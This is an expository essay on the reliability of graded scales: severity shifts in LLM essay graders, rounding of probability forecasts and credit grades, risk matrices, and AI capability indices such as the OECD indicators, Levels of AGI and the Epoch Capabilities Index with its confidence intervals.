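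Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance in the Portuguese scores shows why. Differences in severity account for 4,048 squared points, graders' differing views of particular essays and topics for 3,716, and variation between repeated calls for 1,877. Averaging any number of calls to one grader removes only the last part, about a fifth of the total. Averaging one call to each of four graders would remove three quarters of the total. The average of all twelve graders would still be 88 points below the human marks, because eleven of them were too strict.

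New versions of a model changed its severity as well. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models:

| Change of version | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest shift is 13% of the scale. The shifts have no common direction, so nobody could have predicted the correction for one update from the previous one. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same while severity changed.

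### What an offset does at a fixed boundary

Suppose a scale of length L has K equal levels, and a grader scores everything b points too low. A score drops a level if it was less than b above the bottom of its level. If scores spread evenly within levels and b is smaller than a level, then

share of scores that drop a level = b × K / L

| Difference in severity | Share of the scale | With 5 levels | With 10 levels |
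|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained markers | 1% | 5% drop | 10% drop |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 1.9% | 10% drop | 19% drop |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | 13.3% | 67% drop | All drop one level, 33% drop two |
| Most lenient and strictest grader | 21.9% | All drop one level, 10% drop two | All drop two levels, 19% drop three |

Severity therefore limits the number of levels separately from random error. If an organisation will accept severity putting 10% of scores in the wrong level, an offset of 1% of the scale allows ten levels, 2% allows five, and 13% allows fewer than two.

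Grading more outputs doesn't correct for a change in how the grader scores. Suppose a system's outputs average 650 points with a standard deviation of 150, and a safety measure applies to systems that average 600 or more. With 100 outputs, the standard error is 15 points, so the system is clearly above the boundary. If the grader then changes as Claude Sonnet did, the same outputs average 517, and the system appears to be well below the boundary. Grading 10,000 outputs would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points and make this wrong result look even more certain.

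Sunkavalli tested a real pass mark of 600. Nova Lite, which scored 148 points too low on average, wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by their human marks. Errors in the human marks can't explain this many failures. A second trained marker had independently marked every essay in one English set, and wrongly failed 4% of them, while the typical automated grader wrongly failed 66%.

Correcting the offset helps a great deal. Sunkavalli measured the average gap between the grader's scores and human marks on 100 essays, then subtracted that gap from the grader's scores on other essays. Nova Lite's wrongful failures fell from 56% to 10%, but its wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark, because the correction cannot remove disagreement about individual essays.

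One correction may not suit every piece of work, either. Graders were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four English sets, showed no such pattern in a third, and were harsher on weak ones in the fourth. Sachdeva and Boudol found that a model's severity depended on which group a comment targeted, with significant differences in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. An organisation whose scale has an important boundary should therefore measure the offset on work close to that boundary.

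This measurement also has to be repeated whenever the grader changes. In Sunkavalli's simulations, scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of the grader detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift, which would move a fifth of scores on a ten-level scale, took about 100 essays to detect.

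## Whether rounding fine judgments loses accuracy when outcomes are known

Graders can agree about a fine distinction and all be wrong, and the expert marks that researchers check them against contain errors too. In some fields, researchers later learn the outcome, such as whether a government fell or a company defaulted on its debts. They can then test whether fine judgments were more accurate than the same judgments rounded to a few levels.

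### Scoring a probability forecast

Probability forecasts suit this test best. Their usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.63 scores 0.137 (0.37²) if the event happens and 0.397 (0.63²) if it doesn't.

Suppose someone divides the range from 0 to 1 into three equal bins and replaces each forecast with the middle of its bin. The 0.63 falls in the bin from 0.33 to 0.67 and becomes 0.5, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. Rounding therefore hurts if the event happens and helps if it doesn't, so its cost shows only over many forecasts. If a share p of the events happen and the forecast is always q, then

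average Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

| Share of events that happen | Forecast of 0.63 | Rounded to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.233 | 0.250 |
| 55% | 0.254 | 0.250 |

Rounding a forecast can worsen or improve its score, depending on whether the forecaster is overconfident. If a forecaster gives a set of events a 63% chance each and 63% of them happen, rounding makes the score 7% worse. If only 55% happen, rounding improves the score.

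If forecasts are rounded to the midpoints of seven equal bins, 0.63 becomes 0.643 and its score hardly changes. Rounding can reduce accuracy more near the ends of the scale. An accurate forecast of 0.02 becomes 0.071, which makes its average score 13% worse because such forecasts have very little error to begin with.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested a common belief in foreign policy that events are too complex for numerical probabilities to mean much. US intelligence guidelines reflect this belief by sorting probabilities into seven ranges with names such as "unlikely" and "almost certain".

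The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The project randomly assigned some people to teams and gave some an hour of training. Each year it labeled the most accurate 2% "superforecasters".

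Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast to the middle of its bin and calculated how much each group's Brier score rose on each question. The table shows the medians across questions.

| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Rise with 7 equal bins | Rise with 3 bins | Rise with 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.121 | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.162 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
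| Trained, in teams | 0.100 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

For most people, seven levels lost very little accuracy, but two or three lost a lot. The best forecasters lost the most, however many levels were used. Their average losses were larger than their median losses, at 40% with seven levels and 236% with three, because rounding made their forecasts far less accurate on a few questions.

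Most of the superforecasters' loss of accuracy came from the ends of the scale. With seven equal bins, their scores worsened by an average of 86% for forecasts below 14% or above 86%, but by only 2% for forecasts near 50%. Distinguishing a 2% chance from a 7% chance therefore improved their scores far more than distinguishing 52% from 57%. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts improved the median score by 0.5%, which suggests that many forecasters were overconfident.

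The position of the boundaries mattered as well as their number. The official US scale of 2015 also has seven levels but is finer at the ends, where "remote" covers only 1% to 5%. Rounding to this scale worsened the superforecasters' median score by 1.7%, compared with 10.2% for seven equal bins. A capability scale meant to separate very good systems might similarly gain more from narrower levels near the top than from extra levels everywhere.

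### How many bins forecasters could support

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the fewest bins that forecasts could be rounded into without a statistically significant loss in the median score. The average was 11.3 for superforecasters. Their regression results imply about three or four for a typical forecaster outside that group. When they analysed questions instead of people, the average was 6.1, and 42% of questions supported more than seven bins.

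An hour of training added about two thirds of a bin, and working in a team added 0.4 to 0.5. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no detectable difference once the analysis controlled for accuracy.

These counts depend on the amount of data as well as on skill. When someone answers more questions, researchers are more likely to detect a small loss of accuracy from rounding, which raises that person's count. Superforecasters may therefore be able to distinguish more than eleven bins.

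Very fine distinctions are hard to verify even when outcomes are known. If events given a 63% chance happen 63% of the time, a researcher would need about 430 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting that 63% is more accurate than 50%. Detecting that it is more accurate than 65% would take about 18,000 forecasts.

Everyone in the tournament answered in percentages, and their answers were rounded afterwards. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy an organisation loses by merging fine answers. It can't show how well the same people would have done on a form with seven options. The forecasters also favoured round numbers. Multiples of ten made up 49% of the forecasts, and other multiples of five another 25%.

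### Credit grades and defaults

Credit ratings are a second case in which outcomes can test fine levels. Rating agencies sort companies into about twenty ordered grades, from AAA down to C, by how likely they are to default. S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) gives the share of companies at each grade that defaulted in each year from 1981 to 2024. It combines all grades from CCC+ down into one, which leaves 17 grades.

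Averaged over the 44 years, each grade's default rate is at least as high as that of the grade above it, with two ties near the top. The order is much less reliable in a single year. The last column below shows the number of years in which a grade had a higher default rate than the grade beneath it.

| Grade | Average yearly default rate | Years out of order with the next grade |
|---|---|---|
| BB+ | 0.44% | 10 |
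| BB | 0.64% | 16 |
| BB− | 1.10% | 13 |
| B+ | 1.96% | 4 |
| B | 5.27% | 7 |
| B− | 8.07% | 1 |
| CCC+ and below | 24.54% | – |

At least one neighbouring pair among the 17 grades was out of order in 39 of the 44 years. This happened in only seven years when the grades were merged into seven broad categories.

Many of these reversals are probably due to chance. At the start of 2024, the three BB grades averaged about 400 companies each. At the long-run rates, 400 companies would produce two or three defaults at BB and four or five at BB−, and the order would reverse in about one year in five. It actually reversed in 16 of 44 years, so simple chance may not explain all the reversals. Another possible cause is that companies in one industry can get into trouble together.

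Merging the grades would give a steadier order but discard real differences. Companies rated BB− defaulted two and a half times as often as those rated BB+, and B− companies four times as often as B+ companies. An investor who holds hundreds of bonds for decades can benefit from these distinctions, even though they often don't appear in a single year's defaults.

The best grades are the hardest to check because their companies so rarely default. The average one-year default rate for each of the top seven grades is at most 0.06%. In the whole period, no company rated AA+ at the start of a year defaulted during that year, so one-year defaults can't show whether AAA is safer than AA+.

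A credit grade also has no fixed probability of default. The default rate for grade B was zero in 2007 and 17% in 2001. S&P Global describes its ratings as a ranking of risk and measures the ranking's accuracy with a Gini ratio, which would be 100% if the ranking were perfect. The one-year ratio averages 83%. The ratio covers the whole scale, so it can be high even when BB and BB− are often out of order.

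### Splitting a scale in two

A pass mark reduces a score to two levels, the coarsest possible rounding. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that splitting a normally distributed measure at its average into "high" and "low" reduces its correlation with any other normally distributed measure to 0.80 of the original value, and the share of variance explained to 0.64 of the original. In a typical test for a relationship, this is equivalent to discarding 38% of the cases, or about 55% if the split is one standard deviation from the average.

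By the same calculation, a scale with equal numbers of cases at each level keeps 79% of the explained variance with three levels, 90% with five and 96% with ten.

Some researchers defend splitting by saying that their measure is too crude to justify finer scores. Cohen replies that splitting keeps the original measurement error and adds rounding error. Coarse forms did worse in the earlier error model for the same reason.

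*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) illustrates the loss with 50 simulated cases. The two measures correlated at 0.30, which was statistically significant. After a split at the median, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant.

A split can also appear to help by chance. When MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.30, splitting one measure raised the correlation in 24% of them. If merging levels slightly raises a correlation, the increase may therefore be due to chance and not to the coarser scale being better.

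Splitting can also create false effects. Suppose a council approves flood reports on quality alone, and better reports tend to be longer. If a researcher controls for quality only as "good" or "poor", length will seem to affect approval, because longer reports within each group are still better on average. MacCallum and colleagues produced a false effect of this kind by splitting two correlated measures.

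They also corrected Cohen's figure for splitting both measures. A correlation of r becomes 2 × arcsin(r) / π when both measures are split at the average. Two graders whose fine scores correlate at 0.8 would therefore correlate at only 0.59 after the split, and would give different verdicts on about a fifth of the reports.

This is a reason to keep the fine scores for analysis and apply the pass mark only when making the decision. A council can still use a pass mark, since it has to either accept a report or send it back.

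### Smaller risks in higher cells

Combining coarse levels causes a further problem. A risk matrix is a grid with levels of probability along one side and levels of damage along the other, and each cell has a priority. In this invented example, both sides have five equal levels, and damage ranges from £0 to £100 million.

| Risk | Probability | Damage | Cell (probability, damage) | Expected damage |
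|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked drain | 41% | £21 million | 3, 2 | £8.6 million |
| Weak flood wall | 39% | £39 million | 2, 2 | £15.2 million |

The drain is in the higher cell, although its expected damage is little more than half the wall's. Their probabilities fall on either side of a boundary, while the amounts of damage, which differ much more, fall in the same level.

The risk analyst Tony Cox described this error in 2008. In a summary quoted by Talbot, who writes on risk management, Cox also said that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. He recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgments built into them, rather than abandoning them.

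According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random ranking when likelier events tend to do less damage. Suppose a matrix splits probability and damage, each on a scale of 0 to 1, into low and high at 0.5, and the two values add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and damage of 0.15 has one high level, so it gets medium priority, but its expected damage is 0.09. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and damage of 0.35 has two low levels, so it gets low priority, but its expected damage is 0.14. In this case, every low-priority risk has higher expected damage than every medium-priority one.

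*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. That would avoid these reversals, but it requires estimates of probability and damage that an organisation may not have. More levels would make the reversals smaller but would not remove them.

### From forecasts to capability ratings

The warning against early rounding also applies to capability ratings. If a grader's fine scores contain real information, merging them into two or three levels will usually discard some of it, and the loss will be largest for the most accurate graders. The forecasting results also show that judgments about complicated matters can support more than a few levels, which some foreign policy experts had doubted.

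The superforecasters' eleven bins are not a target for a capability scale, because its scores lack the shared meaning that probabilities have. Events given a 70% chance should happen seven times in ten, so two forecasters who say 70% and 80% disagree about how likely an event is, and enough outcomes will show who is closer. When one grader gives a flood report 70 out of 100 and another gives it 80, they may have the same opinion of the report, and the first may just grade more strictly.

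Forecasters also find out what happened, so they can learn that they are overconfident and adjust. People who practised naming line lengths improved in a similar way when they learned the correct answers. Most people who rate AI systems never learn what the correct rating was, so a grader who is too harsh may stay too harsh. Credit grades resemble capability levels more than forecasts do, because they are ordered but have no fixed meaning. Even so, credit raters can check their grades against defaults, while capability raters usually have no such check.

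Some capability ratings could become forecasts. A grader could give the probability that an engineer will find a factual error in a flood report, instead of scoring the report's accuracy from 0 to 100. An engineer would then check a sample of the reports, and the organisation could calculate Brier scores and test how much less accurate the forecasts become when rounded. This works only if someone can later check the quality being rated and the outcome is reasonably common. If a level concerns a rare disaster, as some AI developers' risk thresholds do, years may pass without an outcome to test it, as with defaults among companies rated AA+.

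## Capability scales now applied to AI systems

Several organisations publish levels or scores for whole AI systems. Some use two risk thresholds, others use five levels with written descriptions, and one uses an index with no upper limit. Few can check their ratings against later outcomes, so how far a rating can be trusted depends largely on who assigned it, what evidence they used, and whether other raters would agree.

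### Five levels for each human ability

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) released nine AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. Each covers one human ability, such as language, vision or problem solving, on a five-level scale. Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the main reason for using five levels was to make progress understandable to people outside the field. The number therefore doesn't come from a measurement of how finely experts can tell AI systems apart.

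A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales. They drew on formal tests, competitions and studies of individual systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgment. Researchers have tested language and vision systems for decades, but have no formal tests for social interaction or creativity. A level 3 rating therefore rests on very different evidence for vision than for creativity.

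As of November 2024, the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates four of nine abilities at level 3 (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and the other five at level 2. The OECD calls this clustering an indirect consequence of how it built the scales, because the lower levels describe steps that AI has already taken and the upper ones describe what remains. Three of the five levels were empty, which leaves room to record progress but gives little information about how the nine abilities compare today.

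The levels don't line up from one scale to another either. Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they state false information with confidence. The knowledge, learning and memory scale places the solution at level 5, while the metacognition and critical thinking scale expects AI to evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD says it may need to harmonise this in later versions. Until it does, a 3 on one scale isn't necessarily more advanced than a 2 on another.

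Each rating describes the best systems in a field, and those systems may have little in common. Creativity is at level 3 because of programs such as AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in board games, while the OECD considers language models typical level 2 systems. In social interaction, GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog Aibo are both at level 2, but they are not interchangeable. GPT-4o remembers social information well but has no body, while Aibo has a body and basic perception but is much worse at solving problems.

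### Systems that fall between two levels

The OECD's experts placed language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3 for language. The models had many of the abilities described at level 3, but they reasoned poorly, hallucinated and could not keep learning while in use. Under the OECD's rule, a system reaches a level if it consistently shows most of the aspects described at that level, so the experts settled on level 3. The doubt appears in the commentary but not in the summary table, which lists only the 3.

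A rule based on "most aspects" depends on how someone divides the description into aspects. Suppose a level has eight aspects and a system passes by showing five of them. If an editor splits two of the three missing aspects into two parts each, the system now shows only half of the ten aspects and drops a level, even though it hasn't changed.

Under a stricter rule in the methods chapter, a rating means that AI can reliably reproduce all aspects of the capability up to that level, although an individual system may lack some. Read literally, this rule would make a 3 for language hard to justify if language models were the only evidence. The same systems could therefore be rated at different levels under the two wordings.

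Two careful panels that independently rated a system lying exactly on the boundary between two levels would agree only half the time. The OECD's overview gives a single rating for each ability, without a range or a count of the experts who preferred the neighbouring level, so readers can't tell a secure 3 from a marginal one unless the commentary mentions it. In the late 2024 peer review, 25 reviewers judged whether the framework was comprehensive and whether the scales in their own fields were sound, rather than rating the systems a second time. The technical report that followed addresses OECD reviewers' early feedback, and the overview acknowledges that many researchers may disagree with the ratings or with how the scales divide up each ability.

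The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026 and a monthly survey of experts starting that year. The survey could show how much experts disagree if it published the spread of their answers. For the 2025 ratings, the experts considered early reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering), such as the preview of OpenAI's o1, but the OECD left more advanced ones, such as o3 and DeepSeek's R1, to the next edition. The ratings therefore describe systems far weaker than the best of late 2026.

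*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) maps the indicators to occupations to show which jobs are most exposed to which kinds of AI. If an ability could be rated either 2 or 3, for example, and the calculation uses only one of those ratings, any error affects the results for every occupation that relies on that ability. Entering 2.5, or running the calculation with both ratings, would show whether the uncertainty changes the results.

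### Percentiles of skilled adults

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work that people can. The scale starts at level 0, for no AI, and defines most of its higher levels by comparison with adults who have the relevant skill. An AI's English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

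| Level | Standard | People a system must beat without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | – |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile | 5 |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | 29 |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | 299 |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | No sample is enough |

The last column shows how much evidence it takes to place a system above each percentile. A system exactly at the 90th percentile beats a randomly chosen skilled adult 90% of the time, so its chance of beating 29 in a row is 0.9^29, or just under 5%. A system that does beat 29 in a row is therefore probably above the 90th percentile. Placing a system above the 99th percentile takes about ten times as many people, even with no scoring errors.

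The 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skill are far enough apart to distinguish. If skill is normally distributed, they lie 0, 1.28 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. A grader with a reliability of 0.8 would correctly order work from the 90th and 99th percentiles 93% of the time.

The harder problem is deciding whom to compare the system with. Suppose practising engineers are on average one standard deviation better at a task than engineering graduates, with the same spread. A system at the 90th percentile of graduates is then only at the 61st percentile of practising engineers. It is Expert if "skilled" means graduates and Competent if it means practising engineers, and grading its work more carefully would not settle which definition to use.

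A general level also requires a system to meet the standard on most tasks. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging overall, though they considered the best language models Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. They called these ratings approximate and said unambiguous ones would need a standard set of tasks, which did not exist.

The OECD criticises definitions of this kind as abstract and hard to measure, citing the requirement that a superhuman system outperform everyone. But its own level 5 is hard to test for much the same reason, because it covers all aspects of a human ability. The OECD also admits that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

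### Levels for tasks instead of systems

Zhou and colleagues, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), wrote 18 scales for rating the demands of test questions, such as attention, reasoning and scientific knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 to 5, with a description of every level. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A system's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

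Suppose a system correctly answers 90% of the questions at level 2, 60% at level 3 and 30% at level 4. Its success rate crosses 50% a third of the way from level 3 to level 4, so its ability is about 3.3. The automated grader assigned each question a whole level, but averaging over thousands of questions gives the system a finer score. That finer score is not evidence that any one question's level is correct.

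The researchers compared the levels GPT-4o assigned with those assigned by human raters. A correlation between the two would not reveal a constant shift. If GPT-4o rated every question one level too demanding, every system's ability would come out one level too high.

Successful predictions would not reveal the shift in the grader's ratings either. Microsoft Research, which took part in the project, reported about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would succeed at new tasks. But when one grader rates both the old and the new questions, its shift affects the system's ability and the question's demand equally, and cancels out. This helps with predicting performance, but someone has to measure the shift to compare a level with human expertise or to replace GPT-4o with a newer grader, as Sunkavalli's results for essay graders showed.

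### Thresholds that trigger safety measures

AI developers use levels in their safety frameworks to decide which precautions a model needs. OpenAI's December 2023 Preparedness Framework had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The April 2025 version kept only the top two, and OpenAI explained that the lower levels had played no part in its operational decisions. A model that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm is rated High and needs safeguards before release. A model that could open up unprecedented ways of causing severe harm is rated Critical and also needs safeguards during development.

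Dropping two levels removed no information that affected those decisions. OpenAI could still keep the detailed test results, which would show how far below High a model was.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, named its AI Safety Levels after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, introduced in 2024, defines separate "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In both frameworks, the developer uses tests and expert judgment to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Measuring rater agreement would also require verdicts from a second panel.

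For a danger threshold, accuracy at the boundary matters more than the number of levels. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 60 on some test, and measured scores have a standard error of 3. A model with a measured score of 58 has about a one in four chance of having a true score above 60. A developer that waits for a measured score of 60 would miss some dangerous models.

How cautious to be depends on the costs. If failing to protect against a dangerous model is 19 times as costly as protecting against a harmless one, the developer should act whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. When other evidence favours neither side, that means acting at a score of

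60 − 1.645 × 3 = 55

At that point, many models get safeguards they don't need. Cutting the standard error to 1 would raise the trigger to 58.4, and most of those models would no longer get them. Dividing the range below 55 into more levels would not help.

Some developers allow for uncertainty about whether a model has reached a given level. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third safety level for Claude Opus 4 without having concluded that the model needed it, because it could no longer clearly rule out the risks that level is meant to address. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level.

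Setting a lower trigger score protects against random error in the tests, but not against a misunderstanding of what they measure. If a test covers laboratory protocols but an attacker's main obstacle is practical skill, a model may score 80 and be harmless. Another model may score 40 because the testers didn't know how to get its best work out of it. Wording such as "severe harm" can also be read strictly or leniently, and running more tests doesn't reduce those differences.

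### A percentage of the way to AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores AI systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Giving every ability the same weight is a way to reward breadth, but other rules are equally possible. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so changing the weight of that ability changes both totals:

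| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Storing memories counts double | 25% | 52% |
| Storing memories left out | 30% | 63% |
| Weakest ability decides | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5's total varies by 11 points across the first three rules, even though its answers stay the same. Unless there is a good reason for these particular weights, a score of 57% therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is closer to the goal than a system with 54%.

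The order of the two models is much more certain than either total. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on each of the ten abilities, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The last rule has a different problem: it rates the models as equal despite large differences in most abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues caution against relying on the total alone, because a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia and might be useless for many jobs.

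### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, a statistical model estimates how hard it is and how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. In simplified form, the expected share of correct answers is

1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

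This resembles the graded response model described earlier, with a whole benchmark in place of one grader's threshold. A system's capability is the value that best fits all its results, so two systems can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other systems link the tests.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Systems with capabilities of 150 and 155 would score 50% and 73%, a clear difference. Systems at 170 and 175 would score 98.2% and 99.3%, and a few badly written questions could hide a gap that small. Measuring the best systems precisely therefore requires benchmarks that are still hard for them.

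The numbers are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores follow from the fit. The scale has no maximum. Epoch describes it as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The equation implies only that equal gaps in score produce equal changes in the log odds of success on a given benchmark, not that people would find the two improvements equally impressive or useful.

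When Epoch launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an AI testing organisation. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. If that rate still held, a gain of one point would mean a time horizon about 15% longer.

### Which differences between models the intervals support

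In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from the previous high of 169. Within days, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score. To judge a 5-point lead, a reader needs to know how uncertain each score is.

Epoch AI estimates this with a bootstrap: it repeatedly draws random data sets from the existing results, recalculates every score, and measures how much the scores vary. Its data from September 1, 2026, which predate both models, give 90% intervals for the leading models of the time. Dividing an interval's width by 3.29 gives the approximate standard error, which for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 / 3.29, or about 1.95 points. The last column below combines the standard errors of two models as if their errors were independent.

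| Model | Score | 90% interval | Points below Claude Fable 5 | Chance that Claude Fable 5 is really ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.8 | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 | 3.8 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 | 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 | 9.2 | over 99% |

A lead of less than a point is hardly better than a coin toss for telling which model is better. The lead over GPT-5.5 is probably real, even though the two intervals overlap. Overlap is a poor test of whether two models are tied, because one score is unlikely to be far too high while the other is far too low.

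If the scores of 174 and 169 were each as uncertain as Claude Fable 5's, there would be about a 96% chance that Claude Fable 5.2 was really ahead. But the intervals widen as scores rise, from 2.3 points for GPT-5.1 at 149.6 to 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5. If that growth continued, the interval at 174 would be about 10 points wide, and the chance would fall to about 90%. The evidence for the 5-point lead is therefore good but not conclusive, and there is no evidence of a difference between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

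Treating the errors as independent probably overstates the comparison's uncertainty. Epoch fixed GPT-5's score at 150, so that score has no interval, and models far above it share any error in how far the scale should stretch. If every distance above 150 were really 10% greater, the scores of 169 and 174 would become 170.9 and 176.4. Each score would rise by about 2 points, but the gap between them would grow by only half a point.

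Separate intervals for each model don't show how much of the error two models share. Epoch could remove this difficulty by calculating the gap between the two models in each of its 500 bootstrap samples and publishing the range of those gaps, because any shared error would cancel out.

Scores can also change after publication. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Jaeho Lee) gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the scores were 169 and 166 by October 23. Epoch fits all its data together, so a model's score can shift slightly when there are new results for other models, and further when there are new results for the model itself. The two scores rose by 3 and 2 points, but the lead grew by only 1, so comparisons between models should use scores from the same date.

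On that October date, five models scored within 3 points of each other: GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. If five models were equally capable and their scores had independent errors of 1.95 points, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by 4.5 points on average. The top score would typically be 2.3 points too high, because the model that ranks first tends to be one whose error raised its score. Shared errors would reduce both figures, but the order within this group is still weak evidence of which model is best.

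The same errors limit how many steps the index can support. Two models near the top have to be about 3.5 points apart before their order is 90% certain. The models released in 2026 in Epoch's September data range from 142 to 162, which is about six such steps, or somewhat more given the narrower intervals of the weaker models. The strata formula, which sets a stricter standard, would give fewer. Reporting the index to whole points is several times finer than its error allows for comparing individual models, but the index is still much finer than a scale with only two levels in use.

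### More questions or different questions

Sampling error comes from testing a system on a limited number of questions. A system that answers 70% of 200 questions correctly has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. With 20,000 questions of the same kind, the standard error falls to 0.3 points. The larger test would measure the system's accuracy on that kind of question almost exactly, but it would not measure its accuracy on other kinds.

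In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the whole index but trailed it on software benchmarks alone, scoring 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A mathematics department and a software company could therefore sensibly choose different models. More software questions would make the 3-point gap more certain, but they would not show how much software should count in an overall ranking.

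The Epoch index uses a statistical model that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more information about general capability. But people still choose which benchmarks to include. If fifteen out of twenty benchmarks tested coding and mathematics, the "general" capability that best fitted the results would mostly be skill at coding and mathematics, and a benchmark for negotiating or teaching would look like an outlier.

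Epoch looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable and not yet too easy. It needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests that rank models by wins and losses against each other. It requires at least four benchmark results per model, and some of these come from developers, who may publish the flattering ones. To limit this problem, Epoch runs its own tests and collects independent results. Developers can also train their models for particular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. Asking more questions from the same benchmarks would not correct the resulting inflated scores.

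A bootstrap that resamples whole benchmarks can capture part of the uncertainty about tasks, because the score then varies with the mix of benchmarks. But it can only draw from benchmarks that already exist, so the published intervals are better read as a lower limit on the uncertainty about general capability.

Epoch had six models each attempt 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place, though they were 3 points apart on the index. The best models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short on tasks that called for broader judgment, such as designing an informative experiment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two newest leaders and found that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its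 employees.

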